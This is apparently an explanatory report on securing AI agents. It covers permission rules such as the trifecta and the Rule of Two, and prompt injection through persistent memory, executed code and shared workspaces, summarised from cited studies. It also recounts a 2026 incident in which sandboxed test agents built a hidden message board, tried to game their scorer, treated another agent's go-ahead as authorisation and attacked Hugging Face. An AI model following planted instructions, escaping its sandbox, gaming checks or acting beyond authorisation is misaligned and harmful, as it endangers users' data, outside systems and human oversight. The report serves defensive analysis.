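Two of the apparent false alarms, {W, X} and {W, S, X}, let an outsider's text trigger code for a single session. The administrator's list allows that, but many offices would want to forbid it. The strictest reading is therefore less overcautious than the table suggests, and it misses nothing on the administrator's list.

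Several organisations proposed changes to the three properties in 2026. In *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*, the security company Palo Alto Networks proposed persistent memory as a fourth, because it allows an attack to take effect long after the agent reads the planted text. According to the news aggregator AI Daily Digest (2026), Nvidia's OpenShell, which isolates agents in sandboxes, applies a "two out of three" rule to sensitive information, code execution and external communication. If that summary is accurate, {W, P, S} would pass, because the rule does not count untrusted content and the assistant has only two of the three properties it does count. The original versions remain in use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the trifecta useful in its June 2026 guidance, *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, and cites Meta's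 October 2025 rule as a possible safeguard for higher-risk uses.

### Objections and replies

An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. Willison (2025), in his series *Prompt injection*, welcomed the Rule of Two because it covered attacks that the trifecta left out. But he objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". He argued that an agent with untrusted inputs and the power to change state could do damage without access to private systems. He added that making an exception for that pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

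Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, whether or not it is private. An agent without B can write to and communicate with only those systems that don't matter to its user's security. It might work in a tight sandbox, for example. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

The reply works, but it makes the rule depend heavily on the word "sensitive". If a system is sensitive whenever changing it could cause serious harm, the assessor must already know where serious harm could occur, which is much of what the rule was supposed to help with. The rule also protects only the user. One of Meta's examples, a research assistant with A and C, fills in forms and sends requests to arbitrary web addresses. An attacker could use it to send spam to strangers without touching anything its user cares about. Meta says satisfying the rule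 does not sufficiently protect against spam, or against lesser results of prompt injection such as misinformation in the agent's answer.

The categories are also coarse, and one source of data can belong to two of them. mbgsec asked how Email-Bot is supposed to tell untrusted spam from sensitive private mail when both arrive in the same inbox. The example assistant has the same problem, because its rules protect only private files and some incoming mail will be confidential too. If the administrator also forbids leaks of mail, W supplies both the attacker's instructions and data to steal. {W, S} and {W, X} then become unsafe, and so do 12 of the 32 configurations. An assessor should therefore check whether each permission supplies more than one property.

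Sorting trusted from untrusted sources can be just as difficult. Meta suggests protecting a coding agent by filtering what it reads by author. mbgsec doubts this would be practical because most code changes carry no signature proving who wrote them.

A more basic complaint is that useful agents tend to need all three properties. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos writes in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that agents already deployed in companies often have them. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that restricting an agent's scope may make it less usable. Meta proposes supervising such agents or letting them change which properties they have partway through a task. It concedes that some popular uses won't fit, such as background processes where asking for approval would be disruptive or ineffective. It is researching oversight by other AI agents for these uses. Those agents could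 also make mistakes or be misled by planted text, so they would not provide the fixed limits that Willison wants.

The objection would matter less if models could reliably resist prompt injection, and Meta's rule would then no longer apply by its own terms. Anthropic reported progress towards this in August 2026, in an announcement that Willison discusses. It had commissioned Trajectory Labs to test its coding agent in "auto mode", which screens actions automatically instead of asking the user to approve each one. None of the 720 attempts against three Claude models succeeded, across 72 attack scenarios that Anthropic had not seen.

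Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He suggested a harder attack that looks like an ordinary set-up step, in which the instructions for a software package tell the agent to download a second, malicious package before running its tests. Earlier defences also give reason for caution. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which Willison summarises, tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although near-zero rates had originally been reported for the majority. Anthropic's result is encouraging, but a single commissioned test does not yet meet Meta's condition for dropping the rule.

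### What the rules can screen for

Both rules work best as a quick check for risks from outsiders. An administrator can apply them in a few minutes, before anyone has written a list of rules or run a test. A configuration with all three properties needs a change or closer study, but one that passes may still be dangerous. Meta warns that a design can satisfy its rule and still fail, for instance if a user confirms a warning without thinking. It calls the rule a supplement to established principles such as least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires.

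Neither rule covers the model's own errors. Another of Meta's examples, a coding agent with B and C, can change live company systems and works with as little human intervention as possible. It satisfies the Rule of Two if untrusted data is filtered out, but a mistaken command could still take those systems down. The agent mentioned earlier deleted an entire database despite its instructions, with no attacker involved.

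Both rules miss the same kind of risk in the example assistant. Once leaks by dishonest employees and the assistant's own mistakes count, 14 configurations are unsafe, and 6 of these have W switched off. An assistant with only P and S, for example, could email a confidential contract to the wrong customer. All six would pass both rules, even on the strictest reading, because the assistant has no untrusted content without W.

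## What persistent memory and code execution add to a combination

Meta's Rule of Two applies within a single session, and the closure calculations for the example assistant used the permissions it holds at one time. Both methods assume that nothing from an earlier session matters and that the list of permissions is complete. Persistent memory undermines the first assumption, because text that enters in one session can take effect in a later one. The list of permissions may also be incomplete if the agent can execute code, since it can write a program that does the job of a tool the administrator has withheld.

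### Two safe sessions with one memory

Suppose the administrator never gives the example assistant W, P and S at the same time. On Monday an employee uses it to research suppliers, with web access and memory on ({W, M}). On Tuesday the employee uses it to send quotations, with private files, outgoing messages and memory on ({P, S, M}). Both configurations are safe under the administrator's rules, because the assistant can't read private files or send messages on Monday, and it can't read an outsider's text from the web on Tuesday.

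One supplier's web page contains a hidden sentence saying that every quotation should go out with a copy of the customer's contract to a certain "records" address. The assistant saves this on Monday as office practice. On Tuesday it reads its notes, opens the contract and sends the attacker a copy. By then the attacker may have taken the page down, and the employee sees only an assistant following its notes. The set to assess is the union of the two configurations:

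{W, M} ∪ {P, S, M} = {W, P, S, M}

This contains the minimal unsafe set {W, P, S}, so it is unsafe.

Memory can also carry private data into a later session that an attacker can reach. If the assistant summarises a contract under {P, M} and keeps the summary, an attacker can request it by email the next day under {W, S, M}. Each configuration is safe alone, but their union is again {W, P, S, M}. Switching P off on the second day doesn't help, because the private data is already in memory.

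Of the 32 configurations, 11 are safe and include M. These 11 form 55 pairs, and 18 of those pairs have an unsafe union.

Some harms need even fewer permissions. In a worked example from *MemHarmBench* (2026), an imported note tells an agent to use a company called Harbor Clearing in future expense summaries, and the agent saves this as a default rule. In a later session, when the note is gone, the user asks for a routine summary. The summary is correct except that it names Harbor Clearing as the recipient instead of Northstar Travel. The agent doesn't need to send anything or run code, because the user can be expected to act on the summary. If the administrator also forbade misdirected payments, {W, M} would be unsafe by itself.

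### Which sessions to assess together

An assessor should evaluate sessions, users and agents together if they share a store, meaning any place where one of them can write something that another can read. The assessor lists the stores, records which sessions and agents can use each one, and combines the permissions of all those connected, directly or indirectly. For example, a research agent may share notes with a drafting agent, which shares a folder with a mailing agent. The research and mailing agents share no store, but text can pass from one to the other through the drafting agent, so all three belong in one assessment.

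For linked configurations A₁ to Aₖ, the assessor calculates the closure of the union, cl(A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₖ). If it contains no forbidden outcome, no sequence of sessions in these configurations can reach one, provided the rules are complete. If it does contain one, the sessions may still be unable to reach it, because the calculation ignores their order and the direction in which information moves. For example, a web-browsing session that can read the memory but not write to it cannot plant an instruction there. To account for direction, an administrator can split M into separate read and write permissions and rewrite the rules accordingly.

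An agent's memory stores are easy to miss. *Bad Memory* (2026) distinguishes between the facts a hosted chat product stores about a user and the memory a platform or harness keeps outside the user's visible workspace. It also describes files that the user may write at first and that later sessions trust. An injection that reaches one of those files can affect many sessions.

Sharing memory between users matters just as much. If a company's assistant keeps one set of notes for all staff, a web page that one employee opens can affect the session of a colleague with payroll access. Giving each employee a separate store prevents this, although each employee's own sessions can still affect one another.

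### How often agents follow stored instructions

The agent's combined capabilities show that an attack route exists, but an attack succeeds only if the planted text gets into memory and the agent later acts on it. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) argues that earlier research mostly studied injections within one session and left this route across sessions underexplored.

In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), planted text from outside caused ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store invented facts about their users. These could influence later conversations and tool use after the original text was gone. Prompt-based defences worked inconsistently across models.

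In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) focused on what happens once an instruction is in memory. They built agents with two widely used software frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and three models (GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). For each framework, they selected 36 real tools and paired a safe version of each with a risky one. They used ordinary conversation to make the agent save a standing instruction, such as to always use the risky version. In most tests, they then cleared the conversation so that only the memory remained, and gave the agent a harmless task. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's tool calls broke its default safety policy.

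Each test was run with no stored memory, with harmless memory and with malicious memory. The ranges below cover the three models and both frameworks.

| What the test measured | No memory or harmless memory | Malicious memory |
|---|---|---|
| Agent picks the risky tool | 0% | 97.2% to 100% |
| Agent runs steps in an unsafe order | 0% | 52.8% to 69.4% |
| Risky choice spreads to other kinds of task | 0% | 97.2% to 100% |
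| Risky choice continues over more than 30 rounds | 0% | 100% |
| Risky choice returns after a correction | 0% | 100% |

The harmless-memory condition shows that retrieving stored text does not in itself disrupt the agent. In some of the unsafe orders, an agent skipped a check that should have come before a later step. A list of allowed tools would not catch this, since every tool the agent used might be on the list. The correction test is harder to interpret because the researchers ran it in one unbroken conversation, so the original instruction may have influenced the agent through the conversation as well as through memory.

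Xu and colleagues also tested the agents without the system prompt's instruction to give stored preferences priority over default guidelines, and the agents still picked the risky tool in 94.4% to 100% of cases. Labelling the risky tool as harmful gave little protection. When the researchers hid the malicious entry among 100 harmless ones, the agents still picked the risky tool in 91.7% to 100% of cases.

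Summarising conversations before storing them helped more. Only 61.1% to 63.9% of the malicious instructions then reached memory, but the agent followed every one that did. The overall rate is the product of the two steps:

P(success) = P(instruction stored) × P(agent follows it | stored)

For GPT-5 mini, the product is 63.9% × 100% = 63.9%. The second factor was close to 100% throughout the tests of tool choice, so most of the protection would have to come from controlling what the agent writes to memory.

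These results don't show how often a web page would compromise an office assistant, because the attacker in the study talked to the agent directly. An honest user might also ask an agent to always use a certain tool, and the agent would be right to remember that. The stored text is dangerous because an outsider wrote it, and an ordinary memory entry may not record its author.

Xu and colleagues tried to restore this distinction by storing the developer's rules separately from user preferences and telling the agent that the rules always take precedence. With the LangChain framework, the attack then succeeded in 8.3% of cases with GPT-5 mini, 2.8% with Claude and 63.9% with Gemini. With LlamaIndex, the figures were 5.6%, 58.3% and 100%. The defence therefore protected the same Claude model far better in LangChain than in LlamaIndex, so an administrator would have to test it in the harness the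 office uses.

Memory can also make an agent less safe even without an attacker. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through software problems for three rounds and keep notes on what had succeeded. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests in a test of harmful coding before this, and 54.4% with the notes in its prompt. Some of the drop may come simply from putting a lot of coding advice in front of the request.

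For their other memory experiment, which is closer to office work, they wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback these had received. Seven models did nothing unsafe in these cases without the history, but with it they often repeated whatever had earned good feedback, even when it harmed the user or the business. The average unsafe rate with the history was 71.8%, which fell to 51.4% when the models were told to treat memories as references and not as rules. In a longer simulation, a service agent whose permissions never changed behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund, and its safety had collapsed by round 60.

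### Code in place of a withheld tool

A list of tools no longer describes what an agent can do once it can execute code, because a program can do anything its machine permits. The assessor has to examine which files the machine holds, which addresses it can contact, which credentials it stores and what remains after the session ends.

This is why the example assistant's configuration {W, P, X} is unsafe even with S off. Suppose an email contains a hidden instruction to send a client's figures to an outside address. The assistant reads the figures using P, then writes a short program that sends them to that address in a web request. The harness records this as a use of the code tool, just as it would if the program had drawn a chart.

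Code could stand in for the other permissions too:

| Withheld permission | What a program could do instead | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| S, send messages | Send data to an internet address | No network connection, or strict limits on destinations |
| W, read outside content | Download a page and print it for the model to read | No network connection, or strict limits on sources |
| P, read private files | Open copies on the machine, or use credentials stored there | No copies or credentials on the machine |
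| M, keep memory | Leave a file for a later session to find | Wiping the machine after each session |

The office already takes the precautions for P and M, but the entry for W reveals a gap in the administrator's rules. They assume that an outsider's text can enter only through W, although a networked machine can also download it. For example, an employee might ask for an unusual kind of chart, and the assistant might install a charting package whose instructions contain an injection. If programs can bring in such text, {P, X} and {M, X} become unsafe without W, and the number of unsafe configurations rises from 8 to 14. To keep it at 8, the administrator would have to ensure that programs can download only from sources that outsiders can't alter.

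Cutting off the network entirely would stop programs from sending data out and from bringing text in. Of the original 8 unsafe configurations, only {W, P, X} would become safe. Every larger set containing it also contains {W, P, S} or {W, M, X}, which remain unsafe.

A program can be written in many ways, so checking the text of commands is an unreliable way to control code execution. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents*, tested a filter that looked for forbidden patterns in an agent's commands. In one class of attack, 17 of 30 attempts succeeded without the filter and 19 of 30 with it. When the filter rejected a command, the agent rewrote it in a form the filter did not recognise. The difference of two attempts is too small to show that the filter made matters worse, but the filter didn't help. Limits enforced by the operating system stopped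 all the attacks in this class because they restrict what a program does, however it is written.

### Harmless tools in a shared workspace

Shah and Kathrotia's main experiment concerned coding agents that use several ordinary tools in the same workspace. The tools never call one another, but they are connected by files, environment variables (named settings that programs inherit) and the conversation, which holds the output of earlier steps. For example, one tool might check a settings file for errors and save a report, and another might post reports to a team's web address. If the settings file contains passwords, the agent can publish them by using both tools as their makers intended. The rule about shared stores therefore also applies within a session, so two tools that can use the same folder belong in the same assessment.

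The researchers sorted the resulting harms into eight classes and wrote 35 tasks for each. The rates below are for an agent with no special defences, running on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| Type of harm | Class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of secrets | Sending out credentials | 94.3% |
| | Setting up a hidden outgoing channel | 5.7% |
| Damage to systems | Overwriting a database | 94.3% |
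| | Tampering with the automated build process | 97.1% |
| | Weakening encryption settings | 100% |
| Unauthorised control | Installing code that runs again later | 97.1% |
| | Slipping commands into another program | 57.1% |
| | Raising database privileges | 94.3% |

About 80% of the 280 tasks ended in harm. The rate was low for hidden channels more because the tasks were difficult than because the agent was cautious, as 33 of the 35 runs stalled before the agent finished the set-up.

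On a larger set that included planted instructions and teams of agents, the rate was 72.9% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 79.4% for version 3.7 and 84.5% for version 3.8. Shah and Kathrotia attribute the rise to better planning and recovery from errors. Some of the paper's totals disagree by a few runs, too few to affect the pattern.

These rates would be misleading as estimates for everyday use, because the researchers designed every task so that completing it would cause harm. Many tasks looked like routine work orders and asked for the necessary steps, so a high rate means that the agent usually finished the job without noticing the danger. The paper also emphasizes that five security scanners, each checking one tool at a time, flagged none of the 32 tools. But the tools contained nothing malicious, so the scanners, which did not check combinations, were correct about each one.

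Another 30 tasks involved delayed harm. The agent changed a test file or build setting during its session, and the change had no effect until an automated build ran later. Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 8 of these tasks (26.7%). In such cases, the changed file acts as persistent memory and the build system executes the code, even if the agent's session ended long before.

### Saved code as a new tool

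An agent with both persistent memory and code execution can write a program, keep it and run it again later. Administrators often grant the two together for this reason, so that the agent doesn't have to solve the same problem twice. The agent can also add to its own tools this way without the administrator's approval.

A saved program can carry an attack from one session to another more dependably than a saved instruction. Suppose the example assistant has {W, M} on Monday, and an attacker's web page gets it to save a "chart helper" that it isn't permitted to run. On Tuesday it has {P, M, X}, and an employee asks for a chart of some private sales figures. The assistant runs the helper, which draws the chart and also sends the figures to the attacker. Each configuration is safe alone, but their union, {W, P, M, X}, is unsafe. The program is more dependable because the model only has to run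 something its notes describe as useful, rather than follow a suspicious request on Tuesday.

Saved code can be dangerous even if no attacker wrote it. Shao and colleagues tested this with 25 cases, each built around a different type of security weakness. In each case, the first task was a harmless request that might lead an agent to create a tool, such as unpacking an archive into a given folder. The second task called for the same ability in a more sensitive setting, such as unpacking an archive containing a file whose name would place it outside the folder, where it could overwrite something important.

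The researchers tested eight models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the agent had handled the later task unsafely. On average, agents did so in 65.5% of cases, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. That average is made up of 34.5% of cases in which the saved tool itself had a weakness and 31% in which the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, usually by leaving out a check. Scanning each new tool before the agent saved it could at best have prevented the 34.5%.

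A sound tool can become unsafe when an agent reuses it on different data. In one illustration, an agent wrote a program to find and remove personal details in customer records, using a fixed list that included names and telephone numbers. The agent later used the program on medical records, where the program failed to remove ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

The 65.5% figure has several limitations. With 25 cases per model, a single case shifts a model's rate by four percentage points. The judge was the same model that scored safest, and it may have favoured its own way of working. There is no comparable figure for agents that write fresh code for every task, so it is unclear how much of the danger comes from reuse and how much from ordinary careless programming. The judge also assessed whether the agent's conduct was unsafe, not whether an attack succeeded.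 Still, an agent that saves a weak tool will repeat the weakness every time it runs the tool.

Agents also acquire tools that other people have written. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, making 371 samples, and asked six models to turn each into a tool. The highest refusal rate was 7.28%, and two models refused only one sample each. When the researchers told the agents to assess safety before packaging a project, refusals rose to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but both still accepted nearly a third of the samples. For tools that agents write themselves, the researchers propose, but haven't tested, scanning each tool before saving it and having another model check it before each reuse.

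### The Hugging Face incident

The clearest real case of agents connected by a shared store is the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, in which agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes and intended each one to work alone, without internet access. The agents could run code and install software from an internal package repository they all shared.

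The repository was the weak point in the agents' isolation. OpenAI's technical report traces the problem to training runs in May, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the repository asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began to reply. The agents had shared credentials for installing packages, which let them create a message board without exploiting any vulnerability. In many cases, an agent had first left a note as external memory for itself, and agents that found it inferred that others were present.

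In early July, the agents used the repository so heavily that it failed. OpenAI's staff took it offline and rebuilt it, which erased the board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had created a new board. The rebuild had removed the old messages, but agents could still write new ones. It also could not undo what the models had learned. According to OpenAI, the agents that recreated the board ran on an internal research model that had been in training while the earlier board existed.

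Two members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then investigated on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended and were looking for ways to trick the automated scorer. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

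The board let the agents do more than any of them could have done separately. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026, web edition) lists several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Of 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in.

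Messages on the board also changed what individual agents were willing to do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had paused after reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. This resembles prompt injection, except that the text came from another OpenAI agent rather than an outsider. Some agents refused to take part after reading the same board.

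An assessor looking only at one agent's intended configuration would have recorded code execution and package installation, but no persistent memory or contact with other agents. The shared repository gave the agents persistent memory and a way to contact each other. Under the rule about shared stores, the assessor would have assessed all the agents together and asked what else the repository could reach. The repository had its own internet connection for downloading packages.

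The rule would not have predicted the whole attack. The agents exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and used credentials that people had accidentally made public to get from the message board to the internet and into Hugging Face. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that it applies to its released products, to measure what the models could do. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, and their data missed a small part of the activity. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise.

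OpenAI similarly concludes that agents can combine vulnerabilities, credentials and permissions into routes that someone assessing each weakness separately may not notice. It has removed the repository from the environment where these agents ran. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that sandboxed agents can reach, so that agents can't use them to get around the sandbox.

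## Why some combinations cannot be ranked by risk

Many pairs of configurations cannot be ranked by risk. An assistant that reads private files but not the web can do different harm from one that reads the web but not private files, and neither is simply safer. An administrator who knows which combinations are dangerous therefore cannot rely on a list from safest to riskiest to choose among the rest.

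### Two ways to order configurations

A partial order is a relation that ranks some pairs of items and may leave others unranked. It has three properties. Every item ranks at least as high as itself. If a ranks at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c, then a ranks at least as high as c. Two different items never each rank at least as high as the other.

Containment is a partial order on sets of permissions, so two sets are comparable only when one contains the other. For example, {W, P} is comparable to {W, P, S} but not to {S, X}. The example assistant's 32 configurations form 496 pairs, of which 211 are comparable and 285 are not. With twenty permissions, fewer than 1% of pairs are comparable.

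Safety gives a second order. Let H(A) be the list of harms that configuration A makes reachable. Then A is at least as safe as B if:

H(A) ⊆ H(B)

Two configurations are incomparable if each allows a harm that the other rules out. They tie if their lists are the same. (Because of ties, this is strictly a partial order on lists of harms rather than on configurations.)

If A lies inside B, then A is at least as safe as B, because under the closure rules adding permissions never removes a harm. But a safer combination need not lie inside the riskier one. {S, M} is safer than {W, P, X} on the administrator's list, because it reaches nothing forbidden and {W, P, X} allows a leak, yet neither contains the other. Containment depends only on the permissions, while the safety order also depends on the list of harms and changes when the list does.

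### The four maximal safe sets

A maximal safe set is a safe configuration that would become unsafe if the administrator added any further permission. The administrator can find these sets for the example assistant by starting with all five permissions and removing just enough that none of the three minimal unsafe sets, {W, P, S}, {W, P, X} and {W, M, X}, remains complete.

Removing W breaks all three. If W stays, the administrator can remove P, which breaks {W, P, S} and {W, P, X}, and then remove either M or X to break {W, M, X}. If both W and P stay, the administrator must remove both S and X, and removing X also breaks {W, M, X}. Any other way of breaking all three removes more than necessary.

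| Removed | Maximal safe set | What the assistant could do |
|---|---|---|
| W | {P, S, M, X} | Work on the office's own files and send out the results |
| P and M | {W, S, X} | Research a public subject, analyse figures and write to people about it |
| P and X | {W, S, M} | Handle correspondence and remember how clients like things done |
| S and X | {W, P, M} | Read mail and contracts together and keep notes for the staff |

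None of the four configurations contains another. A configuration is safe if and only if at least one of these four contains it.

The number of permissions is a poor guide to risk, because the safe set {P, S, M, X} has four and the unsafe set {W, M, X} has only three.

### How many configurations can be incomparable

Sperner's theorem (1928) gives the largest number of permission combinations that can be chosen so that none contains another. For five permissions, that number is 10.

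With five permissions, a collection of permission sets in which no set contains another can have at most ten sets. The five permissions can be granted one at a time in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, and each order produces a series of sets, each contained in the next. A particular set of two permissions appears in 2! × 3! = 12 of these orders, and so does a particular set of three. Sets of any other size appear in at least 24. No two sets from the collection can appear in the same order, because one would then contain the other. Each set in the collection therefore accounts for at least 12 different orders, so there can be at most 120 ÷ 12 = 10 sets. The ten pairs of permissions reach this limit, and so do the ten triples.

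For twenty permissions the limit is 184,756.

These figures concern containment, and the safety order may rank or tie many of the same configurations. For example, all ten pairs of permissions are safe on the administrator's list, so they tie. Whether their differences matter depends on which other harms the office cares about.

### How the order changes with the harm

The four maximal safe sets also tie on the administrator's list, since none of them reaches either forbidden outcome. But that list covers only two outcomes, both caused by outsiders. A longer list separates the four sets:

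| Possible harm | Permissions needed | {P, S, M, X} | {W, S, X} | {W, S, M} | {W, P, M} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider causes a private file to leak | W, P, and S or X | no | no | no | no |
| An outsider's saved instruction keeps running code | W, M, X | no | no | no | no |
| A mistake or a dishonest employee sends a private file outside | P, and S or X | yes | no | no | no |
| Mistaken code destroys files | X | yes | yes | no | no |
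| An outsider's text makes code destroy files | W, X | no | yes | no | no |
| An outsider's text causes false messages to go out | W, and S or X | no | yes | yes | no |
| An outsider's text leaves a false note in memory | W, M | no | no | yes | yes |

The set {P, S, M, X} is the best of the four against planted instructions, because the assistant reads nothing from the web or incoming mail. But it is also the set in which the model's own errors can do the most harm, because the assistant can open private files and has two ways to send them out. It is therefore the safest or the riskiest of the four, depending on whether an office worries more about hostile emails or careless mistakes.

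One pair can be ranked even though neither set contains the other. {W, S, M} allows every harm that {W, P, M} allows and also lets false messages go out, so {W, P, M} is the safer of the two on this list.

Adding a harm to the forbidden list can remove a candidate. Suppose the administrator also rules out an outsider destroying files through code the assistant runs. The pair {W, X} is then unsafe by itself, so {W, P, X} and {W, M, X} are no longer minimal unsafe sets. Only {W, X} and {W, P, S} remain, and the number of unsafe configurations rises from 8 to 10. This leaves three maximal safe sets: {P, S, M, X}, {W, S, M} and {W, P, M}.

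Suppose the administrator leaves file destruction off the list but forbids leaks from any source, which makes {P, S} and {P, X} unsafe, as before. Then {W, S, X} remains a candidate, but {P, S, M, X} is ruled out, and its largest safe subset is {S, M, X}. The two additions therefore remove different candidates, and the list of permissions gives no basis for deciding which addition matters more.

### Putting risk into a single number

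A numerical score ranks every pair of configurations, including pairs that have no inherent order. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes one such score, the "blast radius". It measures how far apart an agent's actions are within a company, on the assumption that an agent acting in distant parts of the company can combine more authority.

Parisel arranges the company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top (depth 0), divisions below it, then departments, and so on down to individual resources. For two actions on different resources, the assessor finds the smallest unit that contains both. If that unit lies at depth D, then:

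blast radius = F × 2^−(2D+1)

The multiplier F runs from 1 to 2 and depends on the more sensitive of the two resources.

| Depth of the smallest shared unit | Value before the multiplier | Range with the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 to 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.03125 | 0.03125 to 0.0625 |

In Parisel's worked example, one agent can write audit evidence in the Operations branch of a company and read legal records in the Corporate branch. The two resources share only the company, and their multiplier is 1.75, so the agent's blast radius is 1.75 × 0.5 = 0.875. Another agent can read from two departments within Operations, and its blast radius is 1.75 × 0.125 = 0.21875. The limit for any one agent is 0.5, so the first fails and the second passes.

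Each resource has a label that determines its multiplier. The label shows whether the resource matters for confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping it correct) or both, and whether it is associated with approving access or with access itself. These labels form a partial order, in which some pairs cannot be ranked. A confidentiality label and the matching integrity label are one such pair, and Parisel gives both a multiplier of 1.35 to avoid favouring either.

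Giving two labels the same multiplier treats their risks as equal, which is different from saying that they cannot be ranked. A hospital might fear an altered dose far more than a disclosed one, while a law firm might fear disclosure more than a corrupted file. Because both risks have a multiplier of 1.35, the score is the same in the two organisations. Other multipliers rank labels that are incomparable. A label for approvals with both kinds of sensitivity gets 1.50, while a label for access with only one kind gets 1.75. Parisel accurately describes such values as policy choices, but the final score alone does not show this.

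The table also shows that position in the company always outweighs sensitivity. Two harmless resources in different top-level branches score at least 0.5, while two of the most sensitive resources in the same branch score at most 0.25. Parisel built the formula this way deliberately and says that it measures "structural span" rather than severity. The combination of reading a file and deleting it has a blast radius of zero, because both actions concern the same resource. The model does not cover availability, physical safety or financial loss.

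Besides scoring agents, Parisel's framework requires the company to authorise each significant channel of influence between them. It also checks for pairs in which one agent can approve what another does. In the worked example, two agents each score 0.21875, well under the limit, but they fail because one controls an approval that opens a release file to the other.

### Risk tiers

A simpler method sorts permissions into tiers, assigns points to each tier and adds up the points for the permissions an agent has. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, applied this method to 15 permissions typical of office software. Four were in the highest tier at 3 points each, eight in the middle tier at 2 points each and three in the lowest tier at 1 point each, so an agent with all 15 scored 31.

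Noyan then measured how many of the 31 points different controls removed, on average, across 100 test tasks set in a fictional company. One control, role limits, gave each department a fixed set of permissions. Another, the task classifier, was a small language model that read each task description and predicted which permissions the task needed. A third removed one permission from certain dangerous pairs, such as reading the database and making web requests.

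| Controls | Share of points removed |
|---|---|
| Role limits | 27.9% |
| Task classifier | 84.2% |
| Role limits and task classifier | 84.4% |
| Both, with rules against pairs | 84.4% |

The score is useful for showing that limiting permissions by task removed about three times as much as limiting them by role. But it counts every removed permission as a gain, even one that the task needed, so an agent with no permissions would score 100%. The extra 0.2 points from adding role limits to the classifier came from two tasks, each of which lost a permission it needed. With both controls in place, 23% of tasks lacked something they needed.

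The rules against pairs added nothing because no forbidden pairs remained after the classifier ran. When Noyan tested the rules without the classifier, they cut the score of three departments' role limits by 11.5% to 13.6% and blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Noyan reasonably argues that a backup control should be judged by what it does when the earlier ones fail.

The percentages are nevertheless a poor measure of the danger the rules prevented, because adding up points for each permission leaves out the effect of having them together. In each department, the whole reduction came from removing web requests, which were worth 3 points. Removing them would have lowered the score by the same 3 points even if the agent had been unable to read the database, although web requests are much less useful for stealing data that the agent cannot read.

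### Why no set of weights works for the example

Better weights might seem to solve the problem. For the example assistant they can't. Suppose each permission has some number of points, and the administrator blocks any configuration whose total reaches a threshold t. Two of the configurations that need blocking are {W, P, S} and {W, M, X}, and two that should pass are {W, S, X} and {W, P, M}. Adding the points for each pair gives:

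{W, P, S} + {W, M, X} = 2W + P + S + M + X

{W, S, X} + {W, P, M} = 2W + P + S + M + X

The two unsafe configurations have the same combined score as the two safe ones. If both unsafe configurations reach the threshold t, their combined score is at least 2t. If both safe ones stay below it, their combined score is less than 2t. These can't both be true, so whatever points the administrator chooses, at least one unsafe configuration will be allowed or at least one safe one will be blocked.

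Scores can work better if they add up signs of danger instead of permissions. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, compared two ways of deciding whether a coding agent may make a proposed change to a file. The agent's software checks for three warning signs, including a forbidden location and a hidden password. One method adds weighted points for the warning signs and refuses the change if the total reaches a threshold. The other treats each check as a gate, so any failed check blocks the change regardless of the other results.

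Zabolotnii took weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6 from an example in a software vendor's documentation. No single warning sign can reach 0.6, so the score let through 56 of the 63 changes it should have blocked. It also let through all 24 changes that needed a person's review.

Adding points can still work as well as using gates. After Zabolotnii tuned the weights and lowered the threshold to 0.05, the score made the same decision as the gates in all 174 test cases. He also proved that when warning signs are either present or absent, and each occurs alone in at least one case, the two methods always agree if and only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. Any one warning sign is then enough to refuse, so the score works as a set of gates.

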